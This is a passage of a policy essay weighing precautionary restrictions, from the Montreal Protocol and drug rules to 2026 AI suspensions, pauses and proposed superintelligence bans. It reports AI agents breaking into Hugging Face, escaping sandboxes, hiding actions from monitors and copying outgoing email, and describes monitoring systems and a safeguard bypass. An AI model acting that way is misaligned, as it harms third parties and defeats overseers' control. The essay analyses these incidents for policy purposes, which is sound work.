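Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the apps during its store's first large purge of outdated ones. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before GDPR took effect. Apple's app store, which GDPR also covers, had no comparable drop. The researchers think Google's changes may also explain part of the fall in new apps.

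Their criticism is convincing for the apps that disappeared. But GDPR clearly had some effect. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed any developers who had given up altogether, so it may understate the harm. Nobody has measured the effect well, because GDPR applies to any company that handles Europeans' data, which leaves few unaffected apps for comparison.

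GDPR shows how a rule can reduce innovation without banning anything. A large company can spread its legal costs over hundreds of products, but someone with one small app may delete it. Apps did become less intrusive after GDPR took effect in 2018, although they were already moving in that direction.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

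The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence and the substitutes improved, governments tightened this to a near-total ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996. Poorer countries got more time to switch, and money to help them do it. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals on the treaty's original lists. According to a UN-backed assessment published in 2023, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

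The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. This estimate comes from a model and depends on how many CFCs companies would have produced without the treaty, but preventing even a tenth as many deaths would be a very large benefit.

The treaty caused some harm too. Asthma inhalers contained CFCs, and the replacements were still under patent in the United States. Jena and colleagues (2015) found that privately insured patients' average payment for an inhaler rose from about $14 to $25 after the American ban on CFC inhalers, and that use fell slightly. Many of the refrigerants that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

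CFC substitutes, which optimists might say made the Montreal Protocol easy, existed partly because of the restriction. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when it no longer expected strict rules and CFCs were cheaper. It resumed the search in 1986, when rules looked likely again. In this case, restriction steered innovation towards safer products, much as supporters of defensive acceleration want for AI.

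Governments could also detect violations, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and scientists can measure them from far away. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell quickly.

### Thalidomide and later drug rules

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In the United States, a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly asked for better evidence of its safety. She was still waiting when the German company withdrew the drug in November 1961. Doctors had already given samples to American patients, and at least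 17 babies were born with defects.

Kelsey was at first worried about nerve damage. The company had the burden of proving the drug safe and couldn't meet it, so she protected thousands of babies before anyone had told her the drug could harm them. Her case is a good counterexample to Wildavsky's claim that anticipation works only when officials know what the harm will be.

But Americans were also lucky that other countries used the drug first. Kelsey's delay worked because evidence of harm arrived from Germany and Australia in the meantime. If a drug or an AI system harmed the whole world at once, a cautious country couldn't learn from other countries' mistakes.

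In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen from over 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards. He found little sign that the average new drug had become more effective, and concluded that the law cost patients as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug purchases.

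Critics objected that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries as well. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law cut it by only about half.

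Peltzman also inferred drug quality partly from whether doctors kept prescribing a drug, which assumes that doctors can tell when a drug doesn't work. After 1962, expert panels reviewed the evidence for drugs already on the market, and by 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had apparently been prescribing many drugs without realising they didn't work.

Peltzman was probably right that the 1962 law delayed some valuable drugs, but he overstated how many and undervalued reliable evidence. The people harmed by such delays are hard to identify. Unlike a mother whose child was injured by thalidomide, a patient dying of heart disease doesn't know that a missing drug would have saved him. Regulators therefore hear much more about the drugs they should have stopped than about those they should have approved sooner.

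### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people. No law required this, but as far as anyone knows, researchers who worked openly complied.

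About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to end most of the pause. They matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, and for riskier work they wanted bacteria too weakened to survive outside a laboratory. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits.

The pause lasted only about seven months, so biologists learned little about the danger itself, but they did agree on how to work safely. Later tests included experiments in 1979 in which bacteria carrying the genes of a mouse virus proved much less infectious than the virus itself. Governments then relaxed the rules, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria. But a voluntary pause among academics could not stop the Soviet Union from expanding a secret biological weapons programme at the same time, in which scientists later used genetic engineering.

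In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, often to learn how it might evolve. The pause covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Two teams had already made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, and accidents at government laboratories in 2014 had raised new doubts about safety.

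The pause stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later let ten of them continue. Meanwhile, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages. The firm could determine which experiments were riskier than others, but it had too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes to estimate the overall risk reliably.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it set up a panel to review risky proposals individually. The panel examined only a handful of projects in the following years, and many scientists thought its remit was too narrow. The three-year pause did not settle the dispute, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The first pause applied only to federal money, so private and foreign laboratories could continue.

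Both pauses ended when officials or scientists agreed on a procedure, although no one had proved that the work was safe. The Asilomar pause was more successful, partly because its containment rules applied to the everyday work of nearly every laboratory in the field.

### How often were the alarms false?

Critics of precaution often claim that governments regularly restrict things that turn out to be harmless. To test this claim, Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged false alarms (*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, 2007).

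They judged only four to be genuine false alarms: an American response to a maize disease, the 1976 campaign to vaccinate Americans against a swine flu pandemic that never came, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, and fears that irradiated food would harm consumers. In other cases, the risk was real, scientists were still uncertain, or governments had never regulated the supposed danger.

The review is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. But four out of 88 isn't the error rate of precaution, because the 88 cases are ones people complained about, not a random sample of restrictions. The three researchers also required strong evidence of harmlessness before they called an alarm false, so they counted unresolved cases in favour of precaution.

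More importantly, a danger can be real and the response to it can still do more harm than good. The review puts such cases in a separate category for trade-offs between risks. Japan's nuclear shutdown would belong there, because nuclear accidents are a real danger. The review therefore barely addresses Sunstein's main objection, that restrictions create risks of their own. It also can't count drugs or apps that a rule kept people from inventing.

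### What separates success from failure?

**Whether a good substitute exists** seems to be the most important difference. Refrigerators worked without CFCs, but Japan had no cheap replacement for almost a third of its electricity. A ban on all AI would resemble Japan's nuclear shutdown, because it would take away tools that hospitals and security teams already use. The loss from a ban on superintelligence alone would be more like the loss of Peltzman's missing drugs, perhaps large but invisible.

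A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, whereas anyone with a computer could copy the encryption program PGP. Few companies train frontier AI models, as with CFCs, but once a company releases a model's weights, people can copy them as they copied PGP. Restrictions therefore have a better chance of working before release.

Scientists could detect illegal CFCs in the air, but they have no comparable way to detect a secret training run. The Soviet weapons programme shows how much a state can hide while other states hold back.

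The biologists at Asilomar knew what they had to agree on. An AI moratorium could work the same way if developers used it to agree on containment rules for dangerous tests. A moratorium that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe lacks such a clear task, because nobody has said which experiment would convince them.

Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA as they learned more. AI changes faster than either technology, so a rule based on today's models could become useless or needlessly strict within a year or two.

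None of these cases directly tests the argument from ruin. Ozone loss came closest, but it was gradual, and governments had more than a decade to act after the first warning. They might have less time to respond to an AI system that escaped human control.

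## What have restrictions on AI done so far?

Governments and companies have restricted AI several times. These restrictions are more direct evidence than the encryption or ozone cases, but most lasted less than a month.

| Restriction | Main reason | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order, 2023 | Privacy | ChatGPT in Italy | Four weeks |
| US export order, June 2026 | National security | Two Anthropic models, everywhere | 18 days |
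| EU AI Act, in stages from 2025 | Safety and basic rights | A few uses of AI, with conditions on others | Lasting |
| OpenAI's first pause, summer 2026 | Escaped agents | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Another containment failure | Training and other work on its most capable models | 11 days |

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat history and personal details. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and on 31 March OpenAI blocked access from Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023).

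Hardly anyone expected Italy's ban on ChatGPT, and the service stayed available in neighbouring countries. Researchers could therefore compare the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days. If coding fell by 5 per cent in Italy and 2 per cent in France, for example, they would attribute the difference of three percentage points to the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, made this comparison for over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The fall they reported in Italians' output, around 50 per cent in the first two working days, refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4 per cent published a release on a typical day, and the ban roughly halved that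 share. Their total activity didn't measurably change, and releases recovered after two days.

A year later, the two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 programmers. It found that Italy's ban had no significant effect on overall output, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems that people had reported in their code. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to do some productive work in the two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes.

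One explanation is that ChatGPT gave beginners bad advice. The economists cite a study in which 52 per cent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and users missed the errors 39 per cent of the time. They admit that ChatGPT may instead have distracted people. *Beyond Code* (2025), by contrast, estimates that the productivity of Italian developers fell by 8.7 per cent immediately after the ban. The studies use different measures and samples, so the safest conclusion is that any effect on programmers was modest and brief. They also measure the loss of one product, not of all AI tools, because GitHub Copilot, which uses AI to complete code, still worked in Italy.

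Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. Google's index of searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose 52 points out of 100 on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, which hide a person's connection to an anonymity network, rose about 9 per cent over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky call this evidence tentative in their later paper, because they couldn't see who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT.

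The ban had a clearer effect on financial analysts, possibly because many companies forbid VPNs on their networks. Bertomeu and colleagues identified analysts' locations from the country codes of their office phones. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies. The published version adds that forecasts became less accurate and that the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, a sign that investors had less information (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*).

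The 2023 version also estimated that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to AI did about 9 per cent worse than those in less exposed companies. This gap is far too large to be explained by the loss of a chatbot for four weeks. A company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.5 per cent of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have feared years of strict European rules, but the estimate may instead be too high. They found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole.

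These studies measure productivity, information and evasion, not safety, and the Italian authority wasn't trying to prevent accidents or attacks. The ban somewhat supports the optimists' claim that restrictions mostly burden harmless users, since an analyst at a bank had to obey it while anyone with a VPN at home could get around it. But within a month it also led to age checks and gave Italians more control over their data.

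### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them, including Americans.

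The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the order falls under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, and it is unsettled whether a model's reply to a foreigner counts as an export. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

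The letter gave no specific reason. An official told Axios that the government had already tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the country's national security systems were hardened, possibly within weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Anthropic's explanation was that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The first reason would require agencies to fix their own computers, while the second would require Anthropic to improve its safeguards.

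Officials justified lifting the order by pointing to Anthropic's safeguards. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing appropriate safeguards and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he lifted the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Fable 5 was back online the next day.

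Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one concrete safety improvement from the suspension, a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. But the company also reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write one working demonstration of an attack, and every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write it too. If this is right, the suspension barely hindered attackers who would have used this technique.

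Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, although it says that government researchers who tested the safeguards also found them extremely strong. Its tests also can't show what the model might have done if someone had used a better technique. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic itself described the underlying model as better at hacking than nearly all human experts. An official who feared that someone would soon find a much broader way around the safeguards had some reason to act quickly.

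The defenders' losses are just as hard to measure. Axios reports that the loss of the models "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies, but gives no figures. Glasswing's partners had found about 10,000 serious flaws in the project's first six and a half weeks. At that rate, two weeks without Mythos 5 would have delayed the discovery of roughly 3,000. The real loss was probably smaller, because the order did not cover Anthropic's older models and the partners had only just received the new one. They were also finding flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them, so slower discovery for two weeks may have delayed very few repairs.

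A less visible problem continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic admits that the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Hugging Face's staff had trouble with filters of this kind in July while trying to analyse an attack on their company.

The order had all three features of what Kapoor and Narayanan call an extraordinary measure. It responded to anticipated harm, restricted millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and skipped much of the usual process. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global (2026)). Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear, public standards. That seems right even if the order was justified, because other developers can't learn much from a restriction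 whose reasons are secret.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union wrote such standards into law with its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It requires risk management, documentation and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. Developers of general-purpose models must disclose certain information, and those with the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

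Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had full powers to investigate and punish developers of general-purpose models (FEDIL, 2026). It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. Enforcement of the bans and several transparency duties began the same day, according to Reed Smith (2026).

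The duties for high-risk uses were due to start then too, but a few days earlier the EU amended the Act with a law called the AI Omnibus (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)). It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review (2026)), and the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, to 2 August 2028 (European Outdoor Group's *AI Omnibus Act enters into force* (2026)). The Omnibus also bans, from December 2026, AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

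The high-risk duties aren't binding yet, so they could have prevented accidents only if some companies prepared early. They may already have cost companies money, because those expecting to comply in August 2026 had to hire lawyers and write documentation well before then. A law postponed shortly before it applies can therefore impose part of its cost without most of its benefit. The delay could still be worthwhile if the necessary technical standards weren't ready, because companies trying to comply would have had to guess how.

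The AI Act's effect on product launches will be difficult to measure because other rules can delay them too. Google launched Bard in the EU in July 2023, months after its release in the United States and Britain, but the Act wasn't yet law, so privacy rules are a more likely explanation for the delay. Companies may also apply European safety tests to their models worldwide, which would leave researchers without an unaffected region for comparison, as happened with GDPR.

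The summer's cyberattacks came from models under test, and it is unclear how far the Act covers such models. It generally exempts research and testing before a release, but it also requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with serious risks that arise during development. If the AI Office reads that requirement broadly, it could demand better containment of internal tests. Otherwise, the EU's main AI law would not cover the type of accident that led OpenAI to stop its own work.

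### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August. Other research continued, and OpenAI said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products" (OpenAI).

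During the pause, engineers separated risky work from the internet, removed shared services that agents might exploit, and extended monitoring to training runs and tests that had gone without it. In the new monitoring system, small detectors check the model's internal activity for each word or part of a word it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine what the agent did and why. OpenAI moved safety research into the new environments first, so other projects waited longer.

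OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models. Over a few years, this could easily cost more than the two-week pause, which took up less than 4 per cent of one year. A company that resents such a pause may have even more reason to resent the safeguards that follow it, and to drop them when a rival gets ahead.

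The fixes did not prevent another failure. In September, weeks after the announcement, a configuration error gave an agent in training limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training, testing and internal use of its most capable models.

This time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). So two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's containment still had serious weaknesses. But the company found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

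OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access for frontier training and resumed work on 1 October, but didn't announce this until 23 October. The search also benefited outsiders, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression program that much of the web uses, and its maintainers released a corrected version (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

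Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the restart. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had themselves found several weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

It is too early to say whether the October repairs will last. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to copy outgoing email, but the incident may predate the repairs, because the company is also reviewing its models' past activity.

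### Shelved releases and broken promises

After internal safety tests, OpenAI also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can check this kind of restraint fairly easily because they can see that the product isn't on sale. But a company can keep using a shelved model internally, and the attacks on Hugging Face came from a company's internal tests. Shelving a model therefore protects the public from customers misusing it, but does much less to prevent loss of control.

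Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, along with its outside hacking tests. But in February 2026, it had withdrawn an unconditional promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, its decision to pause depends partly on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors.

This change is more defensible than it looks. A pause by one company may do little to reduce the dangers of a race if its rivals carry on. But it can still prevent accidents at that company. OpenAI's repairs made its own agents less likely to attack someone, regardless of what its rivals did. An unconditional promise therefore makes most sense for containment failures, which a company should fix just as quickly when it is behind in the race as when it is ahead.

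### How much can short halts tell us?

Suppose a company's agents cause a serious incident once every 30 days on average. Even if an 18-day halt had no effect, there would be about a 55 per cent chance of no incident during it. The halt would have to last about three months for that chance to fall to roughly 5 per cent, which would make luck an unlikely explanation for the absence of incidents. None of the four short halts in the table lasted that long.

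Comparing incident counts from before and after a halt can also mislead, because better monitoring finds incidents that a company would have missed before. OpenAI had warned dozens of outside organisations about its agents by late September and more than 100 by late October. The company was still searching its old records, so the rise doesn't mean that its agents became more dangerous in October.

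After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI examined each type of research separately and let some resume sooner than others. It could use this staggered restart to produce better evidence. If it published how often agents in each type of work tried to escape and how often they succeeded, both before and after the new controls, independent researchers could estimate how much the controls helped. They would need to allow for changes in the models over the same period.

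The harm done by short halts is somewhat better known, and it looks modest. Italian programmers adapted within days, and OpenAI lost a few weeks of some of its training. A government or company that has found a specific fault can therefore usually justify stopping briefly to repair it. A long ban on all AI could do far more harm per week, because it would remove the alternatives that were available during these short restrictions. Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, and Anthropic's customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8.

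## Could a ban on advanced AI be enforced?

Most restrictions on AI so far have been easy to enforce because each applied to one company that was willing to comply. A lasting ban would also have to stop developers who hide their work. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and a research institute has drafted a treaty that describes how a ban might be enforced.

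### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their superintelligence bill on 23 September 2026. It defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or a system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary from Sanders and Casar also covered systems that "match" people across a broad range of tasks. Frontier models already do that for many tasks, so the earlier wording might have banned products now on sale.

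The bill would also pause work on AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hiring people to write weak rules quickly.

After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. This may be the bill's strictest part, because existing models have already deceived people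 in tests, so a strict department could ban models that are far from superintelligent.

People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the department could have dangerous systems disconnected or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", the bill's term for being forced to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). These penalties would probably deter an American company but not a laboratory abroad.

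The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions were still in committee after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his then, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Even if the bill passed, the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

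### A British bill and a draft treaty

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition avoids comparing AI with human intelligence, but officials may not know that a system has this ability until someone has built it. The bill would therefore also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources people could use to build superintelligence.

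*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* considered this one unlikely to get far past its second reading, which Parliament had scheduled for 13 November.

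The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published its draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, with stricter limits than those in the American bill:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.
- Developers would have to declare training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and let inspectors monitor them.
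- Nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- Countries would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. An H100 can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

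### How would inspectors measure training?

The number of operations needed to train a typical language model is about six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Inspectors could check the total a developer declares against its hardware. 10,000 H100s take about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations. If a company declared a tenth of that but its chips ran at full power all month, it would have to account for the rest of the computation.

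The law would need to count all stages of training together. Otherwise, a company could stop just below the limit, rename the model and continue training. It could also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities with far fewer operations in its own training.

To enforce a ban, governments would track advanced AI chips from the factory to the data centre. Nearly all of these chips come from a few factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The factories depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A chip can also show roughly where it is by answering a coded signal from a server at a known location. If the answer arrives within two milliseconds of the server sending the signal, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. But knowing where a chip is doesn't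 show what it is computing.

To check that, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would later test whether these records match the training the company declared. If 1 per cent of a data centre's records came from a secret run, checking 300 records at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Rival states would also have to agree on equipment that both trust and that doesn't reveal either side's secrets.

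At home, governments could demand access by law. Sanders's separate data-centre bill in the U.S. Senate would let the Energy Department inspect and subpoena large AI data centres and require it to publish a detailed quarterly report on each one, according to a summary of the bill.

Inspectors can't take samples at a site they don't know about. The largest AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts and are easy to see from space, but 10,000 H100s need only about 14 megawatts with cooling, no more than many ordinary data centres use. Finding a site of that size would take electricity records, spies or an employee willing to report it. Such employees probably exist, since several people at leading AI companies endorsed the American bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

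### Are AI chips like enriched uranium?

Kapoor and Narayanan see no physical bottleneck for AI comparable to enriched uranium for nuclear bombs. Advocates of a ban often reply that AI chips are such a bottleneck. Anyone can read published AI research, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that only a few factories can make.

The comparison with uranium works quite well for new chips. Pakistan and North Korea both enriched uranium, but no company has a commercial substitute for ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. Governments that controlled those machines and the factories using them could limit the supply of new chips.

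Enforcement works less well for chips that people already have. Companies have bought millions of them, and hospitals and banks use them for harmless work, so inspectors would need to check who owns the chips and judge what each owner is doing with them. If the world had chips equivalent to 10 million H100s and one in a thousand went missing, someone could use those 10,000 to complete a 10^25-operation training run in a month.

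The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is also fairly stable, because it depends largely on physics. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling.

Nuclear inspections have a mixed record. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and the inspectors discovered its full scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. An AI ban that kept the number of developers small without stopping them all would succeed if the danger came from having many developers, but it would fail if one superintelligence were enough to end humanity.

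### How quickly would a computing limit go out of date?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or close to a threefold improvement each year. The table shows how many operations would match what 10^25 operations achieve today, at that rate and at a faster one.

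| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^21 |

A developer with 1,000 H100s would need about 290 days for the original run. After two years, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 32 days at the slower rate or eight days at the faster one. After four years at the faster rate, even 16 H100s, which the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored, could do it in two weeks.

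Both rates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year. Progress also differs between tasks, and a technique that makes a huge training run more efficient may do much less for a small one.

Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but this would gradually bring universities and small companies under rules written for a few very large companies. The draft treaty tries to slow the erosion by restricting research. That could help a lot, because researchers often need large experiments to learn which new methods work, but it would mean punishing people for studying algorithms.

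A ban aimed only at superintelligence could be enforced for longer. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2022, and it was nowhere near superintelligent. Suppose training a superintelligence would take 10^28 operations with today's methods, though nobody knows the real number. If methods became three times as efficient each year, it would take more than six years before 10^25 operations were enough. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would take almost four. Until then, governments would mainly have to stop the largest training runs, which are the easiest to find.

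### What have chip export controls achieved?

The closest test of whether a ban could be enforced is the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The United States began restricting sales in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, including the H800, which the US government banned from sale to China in October 2023.

By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had H800s. It used 2,048 of them to train DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024 and performed about as well as leading American models on many tests. The training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the formula above, so a limit of 10^25 would have allowed it.

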